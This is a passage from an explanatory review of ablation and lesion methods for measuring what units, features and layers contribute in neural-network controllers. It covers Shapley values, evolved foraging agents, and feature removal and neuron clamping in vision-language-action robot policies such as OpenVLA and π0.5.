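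Jeong and colleagues also tried to steer the arm by editing these activations just before the output network. They edited along the direction of the probe that reads a mug's current position or distance. For the white mug's height, moving from the most negative to the most positive edit lowered the mug by 2.2 mm. For the white mug's distance to its plate, the edit changed the distance in the wrong direction at all 20 states they tested, by a median of 11.3 mm. They suggest that the policy may be compensating for a false state, as MolmoBot does with its wrist, but they did not test this.

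A direction calculated by chaining two effects did work: theמוproduct model gives the effect of a change in the chunk on the mug, and the output network's derivatives give the effect of a change in the activations on the chunk. This direction moved the chosen quantity steadily the right way at 138 of 140 states. The effect on the white mug's height was 12.9 mm, the same as for the best direction found by trying edits in the simulator. The static probe had no information about how the output network would respond.

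### Few dimensions, many units

In these results, policies represent a position in about three dimensions, the gripper command in one or a few, and near and far distances in separate sets of directions. The number of dimensions doesn't determine the number of units, because a single direction can have a large weight on one unit or small weights on hundreds.

One way to count the units behind a direction is to scale its weights so that their squares add up to 1, and compute

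$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^4}.$$

$N$ is 1 if one unit has all the weight, and 768 if all 768 units of MolmoBot's action expert share it equally. A random direction in that layer has an $N of roughly 256$, and a position encoded along three such directions would involve nearly every unit. The gripper command could be almost one-dimensional and still have an $N$ anywhere from 1 to 768.

None of the three main studies, on MolmoBot, ProbeAct and the two mugs, reports the per-unit weights this calculation needs. Zhang and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues first compress the activations into principal components, each of which mixes the layer's units, and then fit their probes to those components. Even with per-unit weights, $N$ would mean little for MolmoBot's backbone, because the probes there read the residual stream, whose axes have no special status.

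Counting units makes more sense in the feedforward part of each layer, straight after the nonlinearity. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) studies single neurons there. It avoids sparse autoencoders, which find meaningful directions by training a second network, because they need more robot data than is openly available. Studying single neurons doesn't show how many of them carry the same variable, but a k-curve for target position or distance, computed on those neurons, would show this.

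## How does an ablation measure what a unit or a layer contributes?

A k-curve would show how many units it takes to read the target's position, but it takes an ablation to show what the arm would do without those units. Neuroscientists have long drawn conclusions about brains in the same way from injuries, which they call *lesions*. In an artificial network, a researcher can remove exactly the parts she chooses and restore them afterwards. The size of the effect still depends on what she removes, what she replaces it with and how she scores the behaviour.

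### What to remove

The smallest ablation removes a single connection by setting its weight to zero. Removing a unit disables all its outgoing connections at once. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a small image classifier by zeroing their incoming weights. This was enough because the network had no biases. A ReLU unit with a bias of 0.7 and no incoming weights would still have an activation of 0.7 on every input. In VGG-19, a much larger classifier, they also zeroed the biases.

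Researchers need a reason for grouping units before removing them together. Position is not a good reason in a fully connected layer, because the order of the units is arbitrary. In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues grouped convolutional filters with similar weights, which makes sense if similar filters can replace one another. The damage can also depend on the size of the group. In some of VGG-19's layers, removing 25% of the filters did far more damage than removing 10%, while in another layer it made almost no difference.

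Removing an entire layer from a plain feedforward network disconnects the input from the output, so the network fails regardless of what that layer contributed. Removing a layer is more informative in a network with skip connections, where the residual stream carries signals past the missing block.

A researcher can also remove a direction. If $w$ is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, the new activations are

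$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w .$$

The distributed layer described at the start has activations $d+p+q+r$, $d+p-q-r$, $d-p+q-r$ and $d-p-q+r$. The direction that weights all four units equally is $w = (½, ½, ½, ½)$, so $w^\top h = 2d$, and the formula subtracts $d$ from every unit. This removes the distance without changing the other three quantities. Removing any one unit instead would leave most of the distance readable and damage $p$, $q$ and $r$ as much as the distance.

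An ablation can be partial. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, multiplies the outgoing influence of one arm's controller by a factor $\gamma$, where $\gamma = 0$ disables the controller. Intermediate values show whether performance declines steadily or changes little until most of the signal is gone.

### Zero, the mean, or a value from another input

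Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and an output weight of 0.5. Setting it to zero lowers the output by about 1.0 on every input. If the output is a joint speed, that could easily ruin the movement and make the unit look essential. But nearly all of that drop is the same for every input. The unit's activation typically varies by only about 0.1 around its mean, so the information it carries about the input changes the output by about 0.05.

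*Mean ablation* sets the unit to its mean, 2, instead. The output then changes by $0.5 \times (2 - h)$, which is typically 0.05 in either direction. Deleting the unit and adding 1.0 to the output's bias would have the same effect. Zeroing measures the loss of both the constant and the variation, and for this unit the constant is twenty times as large as the variation.

Zero is a reasonable replacement for a unit that is usually silent, such as a ReLU unit that responds only to contact. The mean can be a poor replacement. For example, a unit that is 0 while the gripper is open and 1 while it is closed might have a mean of 0.5, which never occurs in normal operation, so we can't be sure how the next layer will respond to it. The neuroscience review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises the same concern about real brains, which an intervention may force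 into a state that never arises naturally.

Replacing a unit's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input always gives a value that the unit really produces. The change is a little larger than with the mean, because the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1$. In the example, the output moves by about 0.07. When replacing several units at once, it's best to take all the values from the same input. Otherwise, a unit for "gripper open" and a unit for "gripper closed" could both be switched on.

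When an ablation replaces a unit's activation, the rest of the network uses the new value as if it were correct, because no value marks a quantity as unknown. If a unit carries the distance to the target and its mean corresponds to 15 cm, then after mean ablation the arm behaves as though the target were always 15 cm away. With a value taken from another input, the arm behaves as though the target were at some other wrong distance. These ablations therefore measure the effect of uninformative or false information, and the damage depends partly on which false value is used.

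What a mean ablation removes also depends on which data the researcher averages. Replacing a unit's activation with a single mean over all rollouts and time steps removes everything the unit conveys. If the researcher computes a separate mean for each time step, the replacement still follows the usual course of a reach, so the ablation removes only what the unit conveys beyond elapsed time.

### The next action or the whole rollout

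The quickest way to measure the contribution is to feed recorded observations to the intact and the damaged network and compare their commands, in centimetres or degrees per second. Only the damage differs between the two runs, so even a small effect shows up.

But people usually care about whether the robot completes the task, and measuring this takes full rollouts. Each rollout either succeeds or fails, so the measured success rate is noisy. With 50 rollouts and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, and the difference between two such sets of rollouts has a standard error of 8 points. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* reduces this noise by testing the intact network and each damaged version on the same trials, with the same random disturbances to the motors.

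A single overall score can hide what a unit does. Meyes and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, which reached 94.6% accuracy. Removing unit 12 of the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly because the network stopped recognising 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points and mainly affected the digit 1. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Four of the 20 units made hardly any difference. For a controller, reaching, grasping and placing can similarly be scored separately. A unit's contribution can also be followed from moment to moment, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) does with repeated damage at several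 sites.

All of these measurements are made without retraining the network after the ablation. When Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one of VGG-19's two most sensitive layers and then retrained the network, one pass through the training data brought accuracy to within a percentage point of the original. Even with about 80% of such a layer's filters removed, retraining brought accuracy to within four points. An ablation without retraining therefore shows what a particular trained network relies on, which can be far more than the task requires.

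### Two units that can cover for each other

Suppose two units influence whether a gripper closes correctly (score 1) or fails to (score 0). Either unit is enough in one network, while both are needed in another.

| Units left intact | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, removing either unit alone doesn't lower performance, which makes both units look useless. In the second, removing either unit alone lowers performance by 1. The drops add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although the most that performance can fall in either network is 1.

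The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. To calculate it for a network, researchers disable every unit, restore the units one at a time, and record how much the score rises as each one returns. They repeat this for every possible order and average each unit's gains. In the first network, the unit restored first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. In the second, only the unit restored last raises the score, again by 1. Each unit therefore gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both networks.

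Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, give the general definition. If $v(S)$ is the performance when only the set $S$ is intact, the value of unit $i$ among $n$ units is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big) \Big],$$

where $R$ runs over all orders and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before $i$. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit that never changes the score gets zero. The values add up to the difference between the intact network and one with everything removed.

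Since both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, we need another number to distinguish them. This is the *interaction*,

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is $1-1-1+0 = -1$ when either unit is enough and $1-0-0+0 = +1$ when both are needed. Equivalently, it is the cost of removing unit 1 plus the cost of removing unit 2, minus the cost of removing both. A negative interaction means that the units overlap, and a positive one that they depend on each other.

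Testing every combination of intact and missing units can take too many experiments. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 200 units have about $10^{60}$. In practice, researchers average over a random sample of the orders in which units can be removed, or measure some of the combinations and predict the rest.

### Pairs of units in the digit classifier

Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units from the first hidden layer. They report that removing a pair did more damage than the two single removals added together, and they illustrate this with examples rather than an average over all 190 pairs. The excess was largest for units 4 and 16. Removing both units 12 and 19 made the network misread more than half of the 6s that it still read correctly after losing either one alone. Removing a pair could also improve recognition by more than the sum of the single removals. Removing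 unit 5 improved recognition of the digit 5 by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 improved it by 0.45, but removing both improved it by 5.16.

They interpret the extra damage as redundancy. That may be right, but a score with a threshold can produce the same pattern even if the units share no information. Suppose two units each correct a different 3 cm error in the arm's sideways position, and a grasp succeeds if the gripper is within 5 cm. Losing one unit leaves the gripper 3 cm off, and the grasp still works. Losing both leaves it 6 cm off, and the grasp fails. The interaction is −1 if the researcher counts successful grasps and 0 if she measures the error in centimetres. A digit classifier has a similar threshold, because its answer becomes wrong only when another digit's output exceeds the correct digit's.

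It is safer to check whether the effects of ablating two units interact in a continuous measure, such as the error in the command, before concluding that the units carry the same information.

### Evolved foragers

Researchers first developed methods for multiple ablations on the controllers of simulated animals. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes agents that forage on a 30 × 30 grid, with 250 items of poison scattered across it and 30 items of food in one corner. An agent senses only its own cell and the three cells ahead, and has 150 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as it can. Its network has 15 to 50 neurons, including five sensors and four motors, with connections in both directions. A genetic algorithm evolved these networks for 10,000 to 30,000 generations. In the successful ones, a "command neuron" emerged that switched the agent from searching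 for the food zone to grazing in it once it had eaten something.

In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin aim to measure each neuron's importance from a modest number of lesions. They assign each neuron a contribution $c_i$, add up the contributions of the intact neurons, and apply an increasing function $f$ to the sum to predict performance. An algorithm alternately adjusts the contributions and the function until the predictions fit the measured performance.

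They first built a ten-neuron network with deliberate traps in it. Single lesions missed three neurons that could replace one another. Ranking neurons by how well their activity correlated with performance gave a high score to a neuron with no influence on it at all. The new method avoided both errors after seeing 64 of the 1,024 possible lesions, and its predictions for 230 test lesions had a correlation of 0.998 with the true results. For three evolved foragers the correlations were between 0.992 and 0.9999. The command neuron got a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons mattered only in the two agents that used feedback from them as a memory. (To test this, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues cut the motor neurons' connections to the rest of the network but let them go on driving the agent.)

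The *localization index* measures how concentrated a task is among the neurons. It is the standard deviation of their contributions divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if one neuron makes the entire contribution. The three foragers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. If $k$ of $N$ neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is $\sqrt{(N-k)/(k(N-1))}$. The first two agents each had ten neurons besides the sensors, so their scores correspond to about three and about five neurons contributing equally.

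Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) developed the approach further on evolved agents in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. They found that it predicted the effect of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did, and they extended it to individual connections.

But a single curve $f$ can't describe every network. Suppose half the score requires unit 1 *or* unit 2, and the other half requires unit 3 *and* unit 4. The network scores a half with unit 2 alone and zero with unit 4 alone, so unit 2 must have the larger contribution. But adding unit 4 to units 1 and 3 raises the score to 1, while adding unit 2 leaves it at a half, so unit 4 must have the larger contribution. No set of contributions satisfies both conditions. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a particular relation between the lesions and the score.

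Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced the Shapley value to lesion studies in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. According to Kaufman and colleagues, their test cases were a model of the circuit that makes a lamprey swim and experiments that cooled parts of cats' brains. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* then applied the method to evolved agents, and in *Neural processing of counting*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used it on agents evolved to count.

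Kaufman and colleagues applied the method to existing data from experiments in which other biologists had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with a laser and tested how well it crawled towards various chemicals. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs. A statistical model estimated the rest, and it accounted for 65–80% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. One pair was the most important for all the chemicals. Contributions were spread more evenly across the pairs for serotonin than for the other chemicals, so how evenly the same neurons share the work can depend on the task. One pair had a negative value, meaning that on average the worm reached the chemical more successfully without it. Later experiments by others found that this pair helps the worm avoid toxins.

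### A lesion that another lesion repairs

Negative contributions are also central to the most thorough of these studies. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders from a compressed version of the screen. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human, so its play was mediocre but clearly not random.

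They removed every neuron and every connection, first one at a time and then in combinations, using 1,000 random orders to calculate the Shapley values. The most damaging single removal was of a connection from neuron 0 to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 altogether, along with that connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input called −4 excites it, and an inhibitory connection to itself keeps its activity low. Without this self-connection, input −4 raises neuron 0's activity above that of the other outputs, and the player stops moving. If the connection from input −4 is also removed, neuron 0's activity stays low and play returns to normal. Neurologists call such cases paradoxical lesions and first described them in cats.

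A simplified version shows how the Shapley value deals with this. Let the score be 1 if the agent plays and 0 if it freezes.

| Connections left intact | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-loop and input from −4 | 1 |
| Self-loop only | 1 |
| Input from −4 only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Restoring the self-loop first changes nothing, and restoring it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is +0.5. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −0.5. The interaction is $1 - 1 - 0 + 1 = +1$. These signs match what Fakhar and Hilgetag found in the real network, where the self-loop had a high positive value, the input had a large negative one, and the pair had the strongest positive interaction. Removing connections one at a time had not shown that the input was harmful. The two values sum to zero here because the agent plays equally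 well with both connections or neither. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the Shapley values as shares of the full score of 337, which is correct only if a network with everything removed scores zero.

They also measured how much each single removal disturbed the correlations between neurons. The removals that disturbed them most also hurt the score most, but the disturbance was unrelated to the Shapley values. The agreement between disturbance and score loss may therefore arise because both were measured by removing one part at a time, so it is not independent confirmation of the single-removal ranking.

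The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important, even though the network plays perfectly well without it. These results are compatible because the Shapley value averages over all orders in which the parts can be restored, and on average half of the other parts are still missing when a unit returns. The value therefore describes the unit's role in many badly damaged networks as well as in the working one. Removing a single unit shows what the intact network would lose, but showing how the parts depend on each other requires removing them in combinations. Neither method identifies a mechanism, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They found the freezing by looking at the recorded activity of the neurons that the analysis had picked out.

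### What to compare the damage with

Removing ten units will usually do some harm, whatever information they carry. If removing the ten units that best encode target distance lowers the success rate by 20 points, the researcher should also remove many random groups of ten from the same layer. If those removals typically lower it by 18 points, the original result is unremarkable. Removing units with large activations tends to do more damage, so a stricter comparison draws the random groups from units with similar average activity and output weights.

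The effect of removing a direction should be compared with that of an equally large change to the activations. The direction found by a probe may account for much more of the variance than a random direction, which would account for about 0.13% in a layer of 768 units that varied equally in every direction. Removing the probe's direction then changes the activations more, and might do more damage for that reason alone. To control for this, one can measure the length of the change at each time step and make a change of the same length along a random direction. This control has its own bias, because activations that normally vary little along the random direction may end up well outside their usual range. A second control guards against this by using another direction along which the activations naturally vary about as much as along the probe's.

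Fakhar and Hilgetag ran two controls on the entire network. It scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game, and 129 when its connection weights were shuffled, so the wiring alone didn't explain the score of 337. They also repeated the Shapley analysis on the network that received noise. No neuron or connection appeared to contribute anything, as expected when there is no skill to attribute.

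A result from one trained network may be due to its random starting weights, so Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more copies of the digit classifier. Individual units don't correspond from one copy to another, so they compared patterns instead. In nearly every copy, removing the units whose incoming weights had changed most during training did the most damage. On average, recognizing the digits 1 and 4 depended on particular units more than recognizing the digit 2 did, but this did not hold in every copy. Whether a given variable is concentrated in particular units can therefore differ between networks that learned the same task equally well.

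Even a large, well-controlled drop in performance does not by itself show that a module is specialised. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* does not treat the size of a lesion's effect as an independent measure of specialisation. This seems right, since losing a module that contributes a little to everything can do as much damage as losing one with a single vital job.

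### How feedback hides or magnifies damage

A controller's errors alter what it senses next, whereas a classifier makes one decision per image. For example, suppose an arm moves along a line towards a target 20 cm away and closes 40% of the remaining gap at each step. We can compare three kinds of damage. The first halves the response, so the arm closes only 20% of the gap at each step. The second adds 0.5 cm to every command. The third is a mean ablation of the unit that carries the distance, which fixes the command at its average over the first ten steps, about 2 cm.

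| Network | First command | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.0 cm | 0.1 cm | 0.0 cm |
| Response halved | 4.0 cm | 2.1 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 0.5 cm added to each command | 8.5 cm | −1.1 cm | −1.2 cm |
| Command fixed at 2 cm | 2.0 cm | 0.0 cm | −20.0 cm |

(A negative gap means that the arm has gone past the target.)

Halving the response causes eight times as much error in the first command as adding 0.5 cm does. After 20 steps, halving the response has almost no effect, because the arm keeps sensing the gap and closing it. But the added 0.5 cm makes the arm settle permanently 1.25 cm past the target, where the 40% correction cancels the addition (0.5/0.4 = 1.25).

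The arm with the fixed command has lost all information about distance, yet after ten steps it is in exactly the right place because the test target happens to be at the average distance. If the target were 30 cm away, the arm would be 10 cm short at that point. If the rollout continued, the arm would keep moving past the target. The researcher therefore needs targets at several distances and a rule for when the rollout ends, or she may wrongly conclude that the controller doesn't need the distance.

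In a real controller, the effect of an ablation can also grow because a slightly wrong movement can take the robot to a position that never occurred in training, where even the undamaged parts of the network give poor commands. To separate this effect from the direct effect of the ablation, a researcher can save the observations from a failed rollout and feed them to the intact network. If its commands are also bad, the unfamiliar situation is at least partly to blame. In a simulator, she can also restore a state from the middle of a normal rollout and start the ablation there, so that a unit needed only for grasping is tested at the moment of the grasp rather than after a reach that has already gone wrong.

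## What happens when parts of a trained controller are removed or replaced?

Lillian and colleagues wanted to know whether the network that guides a metal loop along a wire has regions with separate jobs, as the motor cortex does. They trained the network from scratch five times, using reinforcement learning on a real robot. In each trained network, they divided the 200 units just before the outputs into ten groups of neighbours and set one group at a time to zero, which gave 50 damaged networks.

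Lillian and colleagues fed every network 24 images of wires, eight from each of three categories, and recorded the sideways movement and the turn it commanded. They left out the forward movement because it hardly varied. A clustering algorithm sorted the 50 damaged networks by these 48 numbers, and six clusters fitted best. Three clusters contained networks from all five training runs, and the other three contained networks from four. They concluded that the units serve six loosely defined roles, that these roles reappear in every training run, and that the network shows "clear localization of function".

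### Do the six clusters show six roles?

Chance would produce nearly the same spread across trainings. Fifty groups in six clusters average about eight per cluster. If eight of the fifty groups were assigned to a cluster at random, the probability that it contained none from a given training would be $\binom{40}{8}/\binom{50}{8} \approx 0.14$. The cluster would therefore include groups from about $5 \times 0.86 = 4.3$ of the five trainings on average, compared with the reported 4.5. The paper does not include this calculation, which is rough because real clusters differ in size, but by this estimate shared roles explain little of the spread.

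The clusters are also loose. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The best score was 0.309, which roughly means that a typical network was 70% as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other one.

The more serious problem is that removing a given group shifted the output in one direction regardless of the image. Zeroing a group removes both its response to the particular image and its average contribution to the output, which is the same for every image. ReLU activations are never negative, so their means are usually well above zero, and the average contribution can easily outweigh the image-specific response. An untrained network would also have some groups that push the loop left on average and others that push it right, and the same kinds of group would appear in every copy.

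Lillian and colleagues reasoned that removing a group involved in turning left should change the output for left-turning wires. Removing a group that acts like a bias should instead shift the output for all wires. Mean ablation would have excluded this constant shift from the measured effect, leaving only the effect of what each group conveys about the wire.

They also observed that no single ablation completely destroyed the network's ability to make a movement, and they compare this with the brain's resistance to damage. Dropout probably helped, since it switched off 20% of the units at each training step and each ablation removed only 10%.

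### Balancing a pole with part of a layer missing

Lillian and colleagues tested damaged networks on still images, so they could not observe the effect of feedback. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, let damaged networks run whole episodes in simulation. They trained a separate agent for each of three tasks. In the first, a cart moves along a rail to swing up a hanging pole and then keep it upright. In the second, the pole starts upright and the cart only has to balance it. The third is to swing up a pendulum that has no cart. Each agent had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers then zeroed windows of units covering between 5% and 90% of a layer, sliding each window along the layer in steps of ten units.

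| Task | Damage to the first layer | Damage to the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Sharp drop even with small windows |
| Pendulum swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Little change with up to a third of units removed |
| Cart-pole balancing | Generally no change with up to half of units removed | Sharp drop even with small windows |

These are averages, and the effect could differ between individual windows of consecutive units. Removing any window of 120 units from the 400-unit first layer had no effect on balancing. In the cart-pole swing-up, removing either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 from that layer made the agent fail, while removing most other windows of that size did little harm. Some removals improved the score.

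Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. The table fits this, because performance withstands damage to the first layer only in the task without a swing-up, and damage to the second only in the task without a cart. But with only three tasks, any other property that sets the same task apart would fit the results equally well. Balancing, for instance, needs only small corrections around one position, which many subsets of the first layer could probably support.

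The layers also work in series, so everything the second layer receives about the cart comes through the first. If half the first layer can be removed without harming balancing, the other half must still be passing on what the second layer needs. This is evidence that the first layer has redundancy, not that it lacks cart control. Since each row of the table describes a different network, the comparison cannot show how any one network divides its work. The cart-pole swing-up agent offers a better test because it must both swing the pole up and balance it. A researcher could start it with the pole already upright, damage one layer, and see whether it can still balance the pole.

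Meyes and colleagues also examined how single units behave during an episode. While the intact swing-up agent balanced its pole, the activations of the whole first layer switched between two distinct states, one for each direction of the cart. Yet single units were only weakly correlated with the motor command, which suggests that many units jointly encode the direction. When they removed units 100 to 119, the remaining units became more strongly correlated with the command. This increase is hard to interpret because an agent that has dropped its pole spends the episode in different situations, which may itself have changed the correlations. Meyes and colleagues acknowledge that they can draw few general conclusions from one kind of agent on three tasks.

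### Features, and the damage done by inserting them

In VLAs, researchers often remove *features* instead of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations $h$ from a list $z$ in which only a few entries, typically 64, are active at a time:

$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b .$$

Each entry $z_i$ is one feature's activation, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction in the layer. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as an open gripper, even if no single unit does.

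One way to check an SAE is to run the policy with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of the original activations $h$. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its simulated tasks. At layer 16, the SAE accounted for 99.9% of the variance, but using its reconstruction reduced success to zero. At the last layer, success fell to about 35%. With the same procedure, π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer tested.

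Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies produce movements. OpenVLA picks each component of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it pick the wrong value. Its failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still. The images then stopped changing, so the policy received no new input that could get the arm moving again. π0.5 generates continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better.

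Grant, Zhao and Wang, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that the form of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) matters too. They compared SAEs that rebuild each token separately with SAEs that rebuild only the average over the tokens. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 90% to 81% with per-token SAEs and to 3% with averaging SAEs, because the average loses the differences between the 50 action tokens. The success rate of X-VLA, another policy, fell more with per-token SAEs (from 95% to 51%) than with averaging SAEs (to 80%).

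A high share of explained variance is therefore little assurance that the policy will still work, because a direction that varies very little can still matter for the movement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns more generally that tools made for language models can return plausible numbers on VLAs that no longer mean the same thing.

To avoid the problem when removing a feature, both groups leave the original activations in place and add only the change:

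$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i ,$$

with $z_i' = 0$. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild stays in $h$, so the damage comes only from the missing feature.

### Removing one feature

Grant and colleagues tested five vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten household tasks. They picked features associated with concepts such as "open" or "bowl", removed them one at a time, and measured success for about 15,000 combinations of concept and task.

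| Policy | Combinations with no effect on success | Combinations that cost at least 50 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | Under 10% at almost every layer |
| X-VLA | 82% | Under 10% at almost every layer |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 40% or more at most layers of the action generator |
| π0.5 | 54% | 40% or more at most layers of the action expert |
| SmolVLA | 28% | Under 10% at almost every layer of the action expert |

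In π0.5, most removals either had no effect or ruined the task. SmolVLA had the fewest harmless removals but also few disastrous ones, so the two columns measure different things. However, the comparison with SmolVLA is not quite fair. For technical reasons, Grant and colleagues edited only the feed-forward output that each SmolVLA layer adds to the residual stream, but edited the whole stream in the other policies.

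They interpret the harmless removals as a sign that several features carry each concept redundantly. This is possible, but removing a feature that the policy never uses would also be harmless, and only removing several features at once can distinguish the two explanations.

The timing of a removal also matters. In GR00T N1.5, removing features only early in a rollout lowered success by 29.7 points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5). Removing them only in the middle or only late lowered it by about 14 points. The robot has to recover from early mistakes for the rest of the rollout, so the larger drop from early removal doesn't necessarily mean that the features carry more information early on.

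Jin and colleagues asked whether they could predict which features matter. They located key moments in each rollout, such as grasping and release, from the gripper's path alone. They ranked features in three ways: by how sharply their activation changed at these moments, how active they were around them, and how active they were over the whole task. They removed the top few features from each ranking one at a time, along with some random features.

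Removing features from π0.5's backbone made little difference, and average success stayed between 94% and 97% under every ranking. In the action expert, removing a top-ranked feature left success at 15% or less, and usually at zero, while removing a random one left it between 73% and 96%. In OpenVLA's last layer, the features that changed at key moments were the most important. Removing one lowered success from 68% to 49% on average, and three of the five features tested accounted for nearly all of the drop. Removing a random feature made no difference.

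Jin and colleagues conclude that the action expert is broadly sensitive, not that its fatal features have a specific role in key moments such as grasping or release. All three rankings found fatal features, and features selected on one task harmed other tasks about as much as the original task.

### How a network can be redundant and fragile at once

A small model shows how redundancy and fragility can occur together. Suppose an arm has to close a gap of $d$ centimetres, and 20 units in one layer each encode $d$. In the next layer, unit $s$ sums their activations with small weights so that $s = 0.4d$, and unit $g$ always has an activation of 5. Activations can be negative. The command is $s + g - 5$, which equals $0.4d$, so the intact arm closes 40% of the gap at each step. The arm starts 20 cm from the target, and over a rollout the mean of $d$ is 5 and the mean of $s$ is 2.

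| Unit removed | Set to zero | Set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 copies of $d$ | Reaches the target | Stops 0.3 cm past the target |
| $s$ | Never moves | Moves 2 cm per step without stopping |
| $g$ | Stops 12.5 cm short | Reaches the target |

The distance is highly redundant in the earlier layer, but all of it passes through $s$, so removing $s$ makes the controller fail. Redundancy at one point in a network does not protect against damage further along. Setting $g$ to zero also makes the controller fail, even though $g$ carries no information, because the rest of the network depends on its constant value.

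Both cases may occur in π0.5's action expert. The expert is a natural bottleneck because everything the backbone contributes reaches the arm through it. But two of the three rankings that found fatal features favoured features with high average activation, which often have a large constant part, as $g$ does. Grant and colleagues also favoured features that are often active. Zeroing a very active feature changes $h$ more than zeroing a weak one, which could explain much of the gap between top-ranked and random features. Setting each feature to its mean instead would show how many of the fatal ones carry information that the policy needs.

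It is still unclear why removals cause failure so often in two of the action generators and seldom in the others. Grant and colleagues point to the precision that manipulation demands, errors that build up over a chunk of actions, and the lack of correction in policies that learn by imitation. But all five policies face these difficulties, so they don't explain the difference. Model width did not predict it either.

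### Turning chosen units up

Instead of removing a unit, one can hold it at a high value. Häon, Stocking and colleagues did this in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, using neurons in the feed-forward parts of the backbone. When active, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They found the vocabulary entries to which each vector gives the highest score, and selected neurons whose entries related to "fast", "slow" or "up". They then clamped 10 or 20 of these neurons at a constant value throughout a rollout.

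In simulation with OpenVLA, clamping the "fast" neurons moved the gripper about 28% further on average than clamping the "slow" ones. Clamping the "up" neurons in only the late layers moved the gripper almost as much as clamping them in all layers (0.086 against 0.098 on average), while clamping them in only the early layers hardly moved it (0.007).

The results on a real arm were more mixed. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in speed or in how high the arm lifted a toy, without mentioning either in the instructions. Clamping "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and clamping "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Clamping random neurons or adding the word to the instruction had little effect. Clamping "high" or "fast" neurons also made almost no difference, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast by default. In the speed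 test, the robot executed only the unmodified policy's movements, and Häon and colleagues computed what the clamped versions would have done from the same observations. This keeps the comparison clean but doesn't show how fast the arm would have moved if a clamped policy had controlled it.

The experiment shows that these neurons can change speed and height, but not that the policy normally uses them to set either. A clamped neuron no longer responds to the camera images, so its effect is a constant push, much like a change to $g$ in the model above.

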